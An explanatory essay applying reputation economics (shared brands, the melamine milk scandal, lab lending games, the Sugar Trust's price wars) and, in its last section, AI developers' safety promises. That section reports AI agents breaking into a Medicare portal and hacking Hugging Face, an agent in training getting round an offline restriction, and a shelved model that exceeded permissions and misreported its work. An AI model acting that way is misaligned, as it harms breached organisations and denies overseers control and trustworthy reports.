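Apple growers in Washington State sell under a common name, but none of them can expel a neighbour who sells bad fruit. Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, compare such a name to a shared fishery. Each producer can draw on the name's reputation by selling poor goods at the price buyers pay for good ones.

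Suppose a grower can save $1 a crate by selling poorer apples, which are worth $6 less a crate to buyers. Each grower sells one crate, and buyers pay for the average quality they remember. With ten growers, one poor crate lowers the average value by 60 cents, so every grower loses 60 cents, including the nine who sold good apples. The table leaves out the delay before buyers notice.

| Growers | Loss to the one who cuts quality | Combined loss to the others | Net result for the one who cuts quality |
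|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | $0 | −$5.00 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $3.00 | −$2.00 |
| 5 | $1.20 | $4.80 | −$0.20 |
| 10 | $0.60 | $5.40 | +$0.40 |
| 100 | $0.06 | $5.94 | +$0.94 |

When one grower cuts quality, the total harm is $6 regardless of the number of growers, but with more than six growers, each gains by cutting quality. If they all cut quality, each saves $1 and loses $6.

In Winfree and McCluskey's own model, which adds time, buyers learn about average quality at speed s and the interest rate is r. In the long run, N producers stop improving quality when a further improvement would still be worth 1 + rN/s times its cost. With r at 5% and s at 0.5 a year, this multiple is 1.1 for a single producer and 11 for a hundred.

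The formula may understate the problem. It assumes that when the group's reputation changes, the other producers change their quality by the same amount, which partly rewards a producer's effort. Winfree and McCluskey infer this because quality equals reputation once both have settled, but it doesn't follow that producers respond to a change in this way. If each producer took the others' quality as given, the figure for a hundred producers would be 110.

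Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, apply the same reasoning to ethical conduct, such as avoiding child labour. Dewatripont and Tirole (2024) argued that competition does not change how ethically a firm behaves if customers can see what it does. Baland and Ferroni show that competition does matter if customers see only the industry average. Each of n firms then receives 1/n of what its own good conduct adds to customers' willingness to pay. Firms in this model also care about ethics for their own sake, so some good conduct survives however many firms there are. Owning shares in one another also strengthens their incentive to behave well. If each of ten firms counted a fifth of the others' profits as its own, its share of the reward would rise from 10% to 28%.

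A minimum quality standard is another remedy. Winfree and McCluskey find that all producers gain if the group enforces the quality that a single owner would choose. Without a standard, producers could threaten to respond to any fall in quality by selling poor goods themselves for a while. But carrying out the threat would damage the name they all hope to use afterwards, so it may not be credible. Such a threat is also harder to organise in a large group.

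The Washington growers had no standard for taste, and the grading system rewarded colour, shape and size. Quagrainie, McCluskey and Loureiro studied prices from 1996 to 1999 and found that the state's apples had a good but declining reputation. The industry persuaded the legislature to ban the sale of the previous year's apples as fresh fruit after 1 October, but a packing company sued, and in 2002 a county judge ruled in its favour. The case fits the theory but does not test it, because the decline prompted the model and nobody compared the growers with a smaller group.

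### When sharing a name makes firms try harder

A firm with its own name keeps all the reward for good work, but its reputation can become so good that the next item hardly affects it. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2017) show in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* that a shared name can reduce this problem.

In the model, one customer arrives each period and meets one of two firms at random. Only a competent firm can pay for extra effort to make a good item more likely. Customers remember the last two periods. If the firms have separate names, a customer knows what the firm she meets made in those periods, if it had a customer. If they share a name, she knows what the two firms made but not which firm made each item.

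Suppose each firm is competent with probability 80%, and good items come only from effort, which succeeds 90% of the time. A firm with its own name has just made a good item, so customers are certain it is competent. The next customer will remember that success whatever the firm makes now, so the firm is tempted to skip the effort.

If the firms share a name, that success proves only that at least one of them is competent. The probability customers assign to meeting a competent firm rises to 94% after a second good item in a row and falls to 71% after a bad one, so the next price depends on today's effort.

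The shared name has a disadvantage one period later, when today's item matters less because customers will have seen another item since, possibly the partner's. A firm with its own name may have had no customer in between, so customers may have only today's item to judge it by.

The table combines the two effects for δ = 0.9. It gives the highest cost of effort at which a competent firm would make an effort whatever its recent record, with the value of a good item set to 1.

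| Chance that a firm is competent | Separate names | Shared name |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Sharing a name helps when most firms are competent, because a firm with its own name and a good record soon has little left to prove. When few are competent, firms need to set themselves apart, so separate names work better.

The opposite holds in trades where a competent firm that makes an effort never fails and an incompetent one sometimes succeeds. There, a single bad item marks a firm with its own name as incompetent, and the firm may give up. When firms share a name, customers cannot tell which one made a bad item, so a competent firm can still repair the name. This difference matters most when customers already expect most firms to be incompetent.

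A shared name works better when firms are impatient, because its advantage comes early. Separate names work better as the group grows, because each member has more chances to rely on the others' work. A shared name may therefore suit a few watchmakers better than thousands of apple growers. Neeman and colleagues note that German car makers advertise their country, while some Chinese and South Korean firms play theirs down. They say this is consistent with the model, but it could have many other causes.

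Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011), in *The Economics of Collective Brands*, point out that a shared name can also help producers who are too small to become known separately, because it gives customers more evidence of past quality. Nocke and Strausz (2023), in *Collective Brand Reputation*, find that combining results from many places in a franchise gives the brand's owner a stronger incentive to maintain quality, but lets each local branch rely on the others.

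### Names that change hands

An owner about to retire seems to have a reason to protect the firm's name only if he can sell the name. David Kreps used this idea in his 1990 essay *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* to explain how a firm can remain trusted as its owners change.

In the product-choice game, a trusted firm earns 2 by working hard or 3 by cheating, and an untrusted firm earns 1. Suppose each owner runs the firm for one period and then sells the name. Customers trust the name as long as nobody has cheated under it. If buyers compete for the name, its price is 1/(1 − δ), or 10 at δ = 0.9.

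An owner who pays 10 and works hard earns 2, then sells the name a period later for 10, which is worth 9 to him today. He comes out 1 ahead, as he would under an unknown name. If he cheats, he earns 3 and has nothing to sell, so he loses 7. He works hard if δ is at least 1/2, the same condition as for an owner who stays forever.

In Kreps's account, employees learn from their firm's culture how they should behave. Tirole classes this as a convention, so other outcomes are possible. For example, if customers didn't trust any firm's name, even one with a clean record, names would be worth nothing and owners would cheat.

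When owners also differ in ability, a sale separates the record from the person who made it. Suppose a name's past results imply a 95% chance that the owner who produced them is competent, but only half of the people who buy such names are competent. Customers who know the name has since been sold should put the chance that its current owner is competent at 50%. If they know only that one in five such names has been sold since those results, they should put it at 86%.

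These figures depend on who buys good names. Steven Tadelis showed in *What's in a Name?* (1999) that when customers cannot see names change hands, able owners cannot be the only buyers. A good name lets any owner charge more immediately. An able newcomer has less need to buy one because his own work will soon earn him one, but he can also keep a good name for longer. In Mailath and Samuelson's *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, competent firms are most likely to buy an average name and improve it, while inept firms may buy a very good name and run it down.

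Secrecy therefore makes the record less reliable, but it also helps give the name a resale value. If customers could see every sale of the name and judged each new owner afresh, a retiring owner would have little to sell and less reason to keep working hard. Neeman and colleagues describe another incentive. In a model by Heski Bar-Isaac, a senior owner who plans to sell has reason to work with juniors who still need to prove themselves.

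### The Chinese milk scandal

In September 2008, a scandal broke in China over milk contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical that makes diluted milk seem richer in protein. The milk killed at least four infants and put about 52,000 in hospital. Inspectors found melamine in some firms' products and cleared other firms, but never inspected most exporters.

Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, used these differences to measure how much the scandal hurt firms that were not implicated. They matched the inspection reports with customs records of each firm's exports from 2000 to 2013. They compared how exports of each firm's products changed after the scandal, allowing for permanent differences between firms and products, changes common to all exporters in a given year, and each firm's earlier size.

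Export revenue at the contaminated firms fell by 84% relative to the national trend. It fell 64% as much, or about 54%, at firms that sold the same kinds of dairy product but had no known contamination.

Some countries banned Chinese dairy products, which would have hurt innocent firms whatever customers thought of them. When Bai and colleagues left out exports to those countries, the two falls were still about 78% and 60%, so the bans do not explain the damage.

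The contaminated firms still lost more than the others, so foreign buyers could partly tell them apart. A firm that sold bad milk bore a larger share of the harm than the anonymous apple grower would. The study measures only what happened after the scandal, so it does not show that firms had cut quality because they shared a national name. Buyers may also have had good reason to suspect the other firms, which could have bought milk from the same suppliers. The structure of the supply chain did affect the damage, especially where links between suppliers and dairy companies were fragmented.

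A clean inspection result didn't seem to help, since firms that inspectors had cleared did no better than firms they had never visited. But few of the cleared firms were exporters, so the estimate is imprecise. Inspectors had also tended to choose larger firms.

Foreign buyers may also not have known which firms had passed. Chinese news reports usually listed the contaminated firms (22 after the first round of inspections), while foreign reports usually did not. Other firms suffered less harm in countries where people knew more about which firms were involved. New exporters suffered more than established ones, which had their own records that buyers could consider.

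## Do people and firms behave as the models say?

In the milk scandal, foreign buyers reacted to a track record, but outsiders seldom know what a firm could gain by cheating or what others believe about it. In a laboratory, economists can set the payoffs and tell the players how likely each type is. They can then test whether normal types give up money early to build a reputation, and whether they stop and randomise as the models predict. Subjects usually build reputations, but the predictions about when they stop and how they randomise have been much less accurate.

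### A lending game with eight rounds

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had a borrower meet eight lenders in turn. Each lender chose whether to lend, and the borrower either repaid each loan or defaulted. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for one version. A lender earned 40 from a repaid loan, lost 100 from a default and got 10 for not lending. A normal borrower earned 150 by defaulting, 60 by repaying and 10 without a loan. An honest borrower earned more by repaying than by defaulting.

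In three sessions, borrowers had a 10% chance of being the honest type, and in three others a 33% chance. Everyone knew the figure. Subjects played the eight-round game many times, so they could learn.

With these payoffs, a lender should lend only if the chance of repayment is at least 11/14, or 79%. As in the entry game, a normal borrower should protect its reputation at first by repaying, then randomise between repaying and defaulting, and default in the last round. The table shows how often a normal borrower should default if it has received and repaid every earlier loan.

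| Round | Lenders start with a belief of 33% | Lenders start with a belief of 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 35% | 15% |
| 6 | 42% | 42% |
| 7 | 56% | 56% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

Normal borrowers built reputations by repaying most early loans, and their default rate rose in nearly every successive round. But they defaulted later and less often than the theory predicted. Some lenders also lent to borrowers who had already defaulted, which no lender does in the equilibrium.

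Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders already suspected that some borrowers with normal payoffs would repay anyway, which would let a borrower keep its reputation for longer. They called this suspicion a "homemade" prior and estimated it at about 17% in both versions. It would raise lenders' initial belief from 33% to 44%, as in the last column of the table, and delay the first defaults by one round.

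They then ran sessions in which no borrower had the honest type's payoffs, and a homemade prior of about 17% again fitted best. Schmidt points out, however, that each estimate used only the first round in which many borrowers defaulted. The rest of the data might not have supported the same figure.

### Changing the temptation to default

Ochs and Neral (1992) ran a harder test of the theory in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*. Their game had six rounds, and each borrower faced the same lender throughout. They first used the payoffs above and got results much like Camerer and Weigelt's. They then reduced what a normal borrower earned by defaulting.

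The theory predicts that lenders will lend less after this change and that borrowers will repay as often as before, not more often as one might expect. A player who randomises has to make the other player indifferent between their options. The lending rate therefore depends on the borrower's payoffs, while the default rate depends on the lender's payoffs, which had not changed. When the borrower's payoff from defaulting is 150, a lender who is randomising should lend 64% of the time. If that payoff fell to 100, for example, the rate would be 44%.

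Both predictions failed. Subjects responded to the new payoffs, but not in the direction the theory predicted, and homemade priors could not explain the difference. Ochs and Neral's data also implied a homemade prior of a different size from Camerer and Weigelt's.

Schmidt reanalysed both experiments using data from every round. One of his models assumed that players sometimes make a move by mistake and that everyone knows this. In that model, a lender could forgive one default by a borrower with a good record, as a real creditor might forgive a late payment.

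In the sessions without an honest type, the standard equilibrium fitted the data so badly that Schmidt estimated the share of random moves at 100%. When he added a homemade prior, the estimate fell to 48% in the first third of the data and 19% in the last third, which suggests that subjects played more systematically as they gained experience. But the size of the correction needed varied across experimental designs, so no single adjustment for mistakes or homemade priors worked in all of them.

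### Price wars in the laboratory

*On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994) reports an experiment on the chain-store game in which one monopolist faced eight entrants in turn. Some sessions included strong monopolists. In the others every monopolist was weak, and Selten's backward induction predicts that a weak monopolist will accept every entrant.

Weak monopolists often fought all the early entrants in both kinds of session, so subjects behaved more as Selten thought sensible people would than as his backward induction implied. But Jung and colleagues also rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions, and Schmidt reports that the kind of homemade priors Camerer and Weigelt proposed would not explain the differences.

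Subjects also respond to whether a monopolist faces one long-lived opponent or a series of short-lived ones, which should not matter in equilibrium. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* found that long-lived opponents challenged reputations much more often than short-lived ones, in both chain-store and buyer-seller games. The proposed explanation is that real players are more predictable than players who randomise as the theory prescribes, so testing a reputation produces useful information. A long-lived opponent can use that information later, while a short-lived one would risk a loss to learn something only others could use.

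The chain-store experiment gives a monopolist only two responses to entry. Predatory pricing is harder to produce in laboratory markets, according to Bruttel and Glöckner (2017). Isaac and Smith found none in 1985, even under conditions very favourable to it. Harrison found some in 1988 when firms could compete in several markets. Goeree and Gomez later failed to reproduce his result with the same design but did find predation in a simpler one. Whether predation appears may therefore depend on how easily subjects can see that a price war would be profitable.

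In *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) varied whether short-lived players could see a long-lived player's past choices. They used some games where theory predicts that a visible record will help and others where it predicts harm, as it did for the honest mechanic. A visible record seldom did harm, and it helped less than the theory predicted. When concern for reputation conflicted with concern for the other player, long-lived players usually acted on their concern for the other player. An honest mechanic who cares enough about the motorist in front of him might therefore replace an engine that needs replacing, even if this makes him look dishonest.

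### The sugar trust's price wars

Outside the laboratory, a price war meant to deter rivals is hard to tell from ordinary competition, because a new competitor normally lowers prices. Genesove and Mullin (2006), in *Predation and its rate of return*, found unusually good evidence in American sugar refining. The refiners used much the same technology, and public testimony and later audits revealed their costs.

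Eighteen firms with 80% of the industry's capacity formed the Sugar Trust, later the American Sugar Refining Company, in 1887. The trust fought two long price wars, the first after Claus Spreckels entered in 1889 and the second after Arbuckle Brothers and the Doscher refinery entered in 1898. It tolerated several small refiners that entered in between. Its president, Henry Havemeyer, testified that when Spreckels arrived with his large refinery, "we either had to fight or make no dividend".

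In the mid-1890s, refined sugar sold for about 43 cents per hundred pounds more than it cost to produce. During much of the second price war, it sold for about 7 cents less than cost. Richard Zerbe, an earlier historian of the industry, had argued that the trust did not sell at a loss and that prices only returned to a competitive level. Genesove and Mullin replied that his annual averages did not show the months when the trust sold below cost.

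They also estimated how low competition alone would have pushed the price, given the demand for sugar and the small capacity of the trust's rivals. During the second war, except for a summer pause in 1899, the gap between refined and raw sugar prices was well below what this estimate implied, even when they assumed that refining cost nothing beyond the raw sugar.

The trust paused its price war in summer, when fruit canning raised the demand for sugar and fighting cost the trust more relative to what it cost its rivals. Genesove and Mullin calculate that the trust stopped fighting when reducing the entrants' profits by $1 would have cost it more than about $4. It resumed the war when demand fell.

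Genesove and Mullin found no sign that entrants charged less than the trust, and a trade journal reported that the smaller refiners followed the trust's prices up and down. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that entrants cut prices first, to persuade grocers and wholesalers to switch suppliers, and the trust only responded.

### Whether the trust gained from its reputation

The second price war cost the trust about $21 million in profits. When it ended, Havemeyer gained control of three rival refineries in return for guaranteed payments of about $424,000 a year. Without a price war, the three could have expected to earn $1.4 million to $4.5 million a year. The saving equalled an annual return of 4% to 19% on the cost of the war. Smaller refiners also added capacity about 43% more slowly afterwards, although other causes could have contributed.

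Several theories could explain why rivals sold so cheaply. The price war might have convinced them that the trust had lower costs, but cost differences were too small to account for much of the saving. The rivals might instead have run out of money, as in the "long purse" theory, in which a rich firm outlasts rivals that cannot borrow. Genesove and Mullin thought this possible but found no evidence that creditors had put pressure on the refiners. Or the refiners might have expected the trust to keep fighting because it had already fought for so long.

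The best evidence that the trust manipulated its rivals' beliefs comes from the first war. In 1891, Havemeyer secretly bought 45% of Spreckels's Philadelphia refinery. The price war nevertheless resumed that autumn, and three independent refiners in the city sold out to the trust a few months later. Many of the refiners learned of the purchase only from testimony in 1912.

Genesove and Mullin argue that the trust pretended to be tougher than it was by extending the war. But the refiners were also mistaken about whether the trust and Spreckels were still rivals, so their low selling prices may have had less to do with the trust's reputation than with who they thought owned the refinery.

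A reputation for fighting also requires rivals to think that the trust might have some other reason to fight. Genesove and Mullin admit that this puts them in a "rhetorical bind", since they had rejected the other reasons as full explanations. They answer that the other motives offered returns too low to justify the wars, but high enough that an entrant could not dismiss them. This fits the theory, which requires only a small doubt, but they had no direct evidence of what the entrants believed.

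If the trust's reputation was growing, deterrence should have become more effective over time. The first large entrant arrived two years after the trust was formed. After the first war, the trust's share of capacity took seven years to fall below 80%. After the second, it stayed at or above that level for about 11 years, until the government's antitrust action. Two wars in one industry are too few to rule out coincidence.

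Entry was also profitable for most firms that tried it. Spreckels earned about 18% a year on his investment, partly because the trust paid well for his refinery. A firm that buys out its challengers may lose some of the deterrence its price wars produced.

### Tobacco, shipping and cash registers

In *Predatory Pricing and the Acquisition Cost of Competitors* (1986), Malcolm Burns found that American Tobacco's price wars lowered what the company paid both for the firms it had attacked and for others that sold out peacefully. The lower prices for the peaceful sellers are the better evidence for reputation, because those firms had not been through a price war.

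American Tobacco also sold cheaply through companies it secretly controlled. Rivals may therefore have sold their businesses because they thought the whole market had become more competitive, rather than because they expected American Tobacco to fight them. Genesove and Mullin also note that Burns did not compare the savings with what the price wars had cost.

Fiona Scott Morton (1997), in *Entry and Predation*, studied how British shipping cartels responded to new competitors between 1879 and 1929. The cartels admitted some entrants without a fight and were more likely to start price wars against weaker ones, such as those with less money or experience. This fits the long purse theory, since poor entrants are easier to outlast. It might also fit a reputation theory in which a cartel starts price wars that cost it little to impress stronger rivals, so the choice of victims does not show which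 theory is right.

Some of the cartels' tactics were hard to mistake for normal business. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan's *Predatory Pricing* describes a cartel that sent empty ships to Hankow, China, to underbid an intruder.

A firm can also build a reputation for toughness without a price war. *Successful Monopolization Through Predation* argues that National Cash Register mostly used other tactics, which raised its rivals' costs or reduced their revenues. Several of these tactics were expensive and brought the company no direct benefit, so they are easier to distinguish from competition than a price cut, which can win customers even if it deters nobody.

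### Seller records on eBay

Online markets provide many more cases than the history of price wars. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Cabral and Hortaçsu tracked eBay sellers' records. When a seller received its first negative rating, its weekly sales growth fell from about 5% to about −8%. Further negative ratings came about 25% faster than the first and had much less effect on sales.

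The theory can explain both findings. A first complaint may greatly change what buyers believe about a seller, and a seller whose reputation has already suffered has less reason to protect it. But the same pattern could arise if the seller's service had begun to deteriorate for some other reason, which would bring more complaints and fewer sales.

Sellers with worse records were also more likely to leave eBay. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their average over their time there. This resembles the lending game, in which borrowers defaulted more often when few rounds remained. But the negative ratings might have driven some sellers away, so the timing alone does not show that sellers planned to exploit their good records before leaving.

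### Reputation in antitrust cases

Courts have to decide whether a price cut was illegal, often without the detailed cost records that Genesove and Mullin had. Areeda and Turner defined predation as temporarily giving up revenue in the expectation of greater gains later. This definition alone does not distinguish predation from investment, since a firm may also cut prices to attract customers it hopes to keep.

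In 1958, John McGee argued that predatory pricing seldom made sense. A large firm loses more than a small rival in a price war because it sells more at the low price. The rival can borrow until the war ends, and if the rival fails, someone else can reopen its plant. In 1969, Roland Koller examined 23 court cases with adequate records and found that firms had attempted predation in seven and succeeded in four.

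The US Supreme Court relied on both studies when it said in the *Matsushita* case in 1986 that firms rarely try predatory pricing and even more rarely succeed. When Bolton and colleagues wrote, no plaintiff had won a predatory pricing case on the merits in a federal court since the Court's *Brooke* decision in 1993.

Bolton and colleagues thought the courts had drawn too much from this evidence. Most of Koller's cases came from a period when the law was so strict that it probably discouraged predation. His sample also left out disputes that ended in a settlement or a forced sale. A later study by Zerbe and Cooper found predatory pricing in 27 of 40 cases from 1940 to 1982.

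In reputation models, a monopolist whose reputation deters entry has no need to fight, which is another reason not to infer too much from the rarity of price wars. Price wars could equally be absent because no firm has ever considered predation, so counting them cannot distinguish the two cases.

In the models, a price war that loses money against one rival may still be profitable if it deters several others, which also answers part of McGee's argument. Bolton and colleagues report that economists generally accept that predation can be rational, but Competition Policy International's *Predatory Pricing* (2022) notes that some scholars still deny it.

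Bolton and colleagues proposed that a plaintiff should have to prove four things.

- The structure of the market makes predation feasible.
- The firm followed a recognised predatory strategy, such as cutting prices in one market to make rivals expect the same in others.
- The firm could probably recover its losses.
- Its price was below an appropriate measure of cost.

The firm could then defend itself by showing that the price cut had a legitimate business purpose or that its efficiency gains outweighed the harm to competition.

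A cable television company in Sacramento, California, illustrates the approach. When a new competitor began to serve part of the city, the company cut its prices there so sharply that the entrant signed up only 170 homes and eventually closed its system. The company spent about $1 million on the campaign and estimated that this avoided losses of $16.5 million a year. No other cable company entered afterwards.

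Bolton and colleagues treated the campaign mainly as an attack on the entrant's finances. One of the company's internal memos had discussed sending a message to the entrant's bankers. Bolton and colleagues thought the campaign might also have given the company a reputation that discouraged later entrants. To prove that, a plaintiff would need evidence that other firms had planned to enter and changed their minds because of the campaign. The lack of other entrants is weak evidence, since the market may have been unattractive.

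The requirement to show that a firm could recover its losses is especially hard to apply to a reputation theory, because the gains may come from other markets, or from keeping prices high by preventing competition that nobody ever sees. A court that looked only for a price rise where the price war took place could miss most of the benefit. But if it accepted any reputation a plaintiff could imagine, firms might become afraid to cut prices at all. Holt and Scheffman (1988), in *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust*, point out that consumers gain from low prices at first and lose only if the rival leaves, and that much conduct that hurts rivals is ordinary competition.

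A cost-based test gives firms a clearer rule to follow, but it does not show why a price was low. Comanor and Frech argue that Areeda and Turner's cost test should remain a useful form of inquiry but be neither necessary nor decisive.

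## What an AI developer's record does and does not show

A kept promise can be as hard to interpret as a low price, because a company may keep it on principle or only because breaking it would not have been profitable. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many safety promises, and outsiders can check few of them directly.

### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose a company would gain G by secretly breaking a safety promise, perhaps by skipping a test so that it can release a model sooner. With probability x others find out, and from the next period on they trust the company less, which costs it L per period. Those losses are worth δL/(1 − δ) today, so breaking the promise pays if

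G > xδL / (1 − δ).

This calculation comes from the endless chain-store game, with a chance of detection added. Applying it to AI developers is an inference from the theory. The numbers below are only illustrations, and they show the largest gain a normal company would turn down to keep its promise.

| Chance of detection (x) | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.25L | 0.375L |
| 50% | 4.5L | 0.75L |
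| 100% | 9L | 1.5L |

A company that expects the next year or two to decide who leads the industry cares little about being trusted later, so it behaves as if its δ were low. Better detection can't fully make up for this. At δ = 0.6, even certain detection deters less than a 50% chance of detection does at δ = 0.9.

The condition also affects what a clean record shows. Suppose observers think a company is equally likely to be normal or committed to keeping its promises. The company keeps ten promises, though breaking any one of them would have gained it L. If δ is 0.9 and x is 0.5, a normal company would have kept them all too, so observers still think the two types are equally likely. A normal company will break the next promise if doing so gains it 5L.

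At δ = 0.6, a normal company would have broken all of those promises, so a clean record is informative. But half of all breaches go unseen, so one clean period raises the belief only to 67%, and three raise it to 89%.

### Promises that are hard to check

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on what they had done since. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

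These scores are an uncertain guide to which companies kept their promises. The study found that, after two years, it was still highly unclear from public information what the companies had done. A low score could therefore mean that a company did little, or that it did more than it disclosed.

According to the study, the causes are vague wording and the lack of any mechanism for monitoring the companies or informing the public. Both reduce x in the condition above, since nobody can catch a company breaking a promise without knowing what would break it. A high score may also come partly from promises that required little sacrifice to keep.

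### How long OpenAI took to tell Australia

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach. The company took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

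It did so by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, although the agent did retrieve non-public data.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised OpenAI for taking "way too long". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

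An opportunist might also have disclosed the breach, so the disclosure is weaker evidence of honesty than that admission makes it seem. Suppose a company loses 1 by disclosing a breach and would lose 4 if it were exposed later. It does better to disclose if the chance of exposure is above 25%. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. By August, OpenAI was searching its records because of that attack, and outside researchers had been looking into the attack too, so exposure was probably more likely than in a quieter year.

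The delay is just as hard to interpret, because a company checking its facts and one hoping to limit the damage would both have delayed disclosure. But slow disclosure weakens the incentive to keep promises even if every detected breach eventually becomes public. If the loss of trust starts three periods later than in the original condition, the limit falls from 4.5L to about 3.3L at δ = 0.9, and from 0.75L to 0.16L at δ = 0.6.

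The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks for them. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing past activity and had notified over 100 organisations. Anthropic, a rival developer, told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. That statement is stronger evidence the more thoroughly Anthropic had searched. If the public counts every disclosure against a company, even a careful company has a reason to search less, much as the honest mechanic had a reason to avoid replacing engines.

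Kwon also said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The promise of immediate notification is easier to check than most, provided later disclosures give the date of discovery.

### The model OpenAI did not release

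In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes exceeded its permissions or misreported what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

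The decision presumably cost OpenAI sales, but an opportunist would also have had good reasons to make it. Customers would soon have noticed an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, so x was high. Such faults also make a product harder to sell. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and after months of bad publicity, when another failure would have been especially damaging. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it gave up only the gain from an improved version.

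The same decision would have revealed more about OpenAI in a quiet year when a rival was about to overtake it. Restraint that customers cannot see would also reveal more. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal.

On 20 September, an agent in training got round a restriction meant to keep it offline. OpenAI then stopped training, testing and running its most powerful models with tools until it had added safeguards, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes. This internal pause may be better evidence than the shelved release, because it delayed work on future models. However, outsiders had to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of what it had stopped, and the company was under just as much scrutiny at the time.

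### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

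Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked, improving the rest and adding measures to make its decisions more transparent. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary by Mowshowitz, reviews the company's account of its old policy. By that account, the policy had led to stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, but it had not produced agreement on how dangerous particular models were, and governments had been slow to act. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments.

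People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a member of Anthropic's staff, points out that the policy had always allowed for revision, particularly if rival developers made no similar commitments. The post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

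An opportunist facing an expensive pause would have revised the policy. A company that cared only about safety might have done the same if it believed that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. The revision is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. It shows more clearly that the pledge lasted only as long as Anthropic chose to keep it. Like the chain-store monopolist's threat to fight entrants, the pledge was not backed by a contract, and it carried no penalty for backing down.

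Openly revising a promise can also damage a company's reputation less than secretly breaking it. Everyone sees the revision, but the company loses less trust than it would from a detected breach because it can explain its reasons. If the loss is a fifth as large, it is smaller than the average loss from a breach with a 50% chance of detection. Someone who counted only broken promises would miss the revision.

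The change also weakens the assumption that a company's incentives stay the same. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that new leaders, investors or rivals will change a company's incentives. The chance that it still has the incentives it had three years ago is then about 51%.

### Whether AI companies share a reputation

AI developers meet Tirole's condition for a collective reputation, since outsiders see each company's conduct only imperfectly. Several disclosed similar incidents in 2026. Some of Anthropic's agents, for example, have also hacked other organisations' websites.

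In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his claim that the attack resulted from "an internal culture at OpenAI" and was only one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

If the cause was OpenAI's culture, the incidents are weak evidence about other companies. If the problem is common to the technology, they should reduce trust in every developer, including those that have disclosed nothing. OpenAI looks better under the second explanation and its rivals look better under the first, so each side has an interest in its own explanation.

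Public opinion does not settle the matter either. In an August survey by JWS Research, before Australians heard about the Medicare breach, 44% of them saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, but those answers do not distinguish between companies. A better test would measure whether companies that were not involved also lost business, as Bai and colleagues did in their study of Chinese milk exporters. If part of the damage falls on competitors, the company that caused it bears a smaller L and has less reason to be careful, like an apple grower selling under a shared name.

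### What outside assessors change

An audit can raise x, but only for conduct the auditors can see. Outside testers have often examined only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants assessors to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

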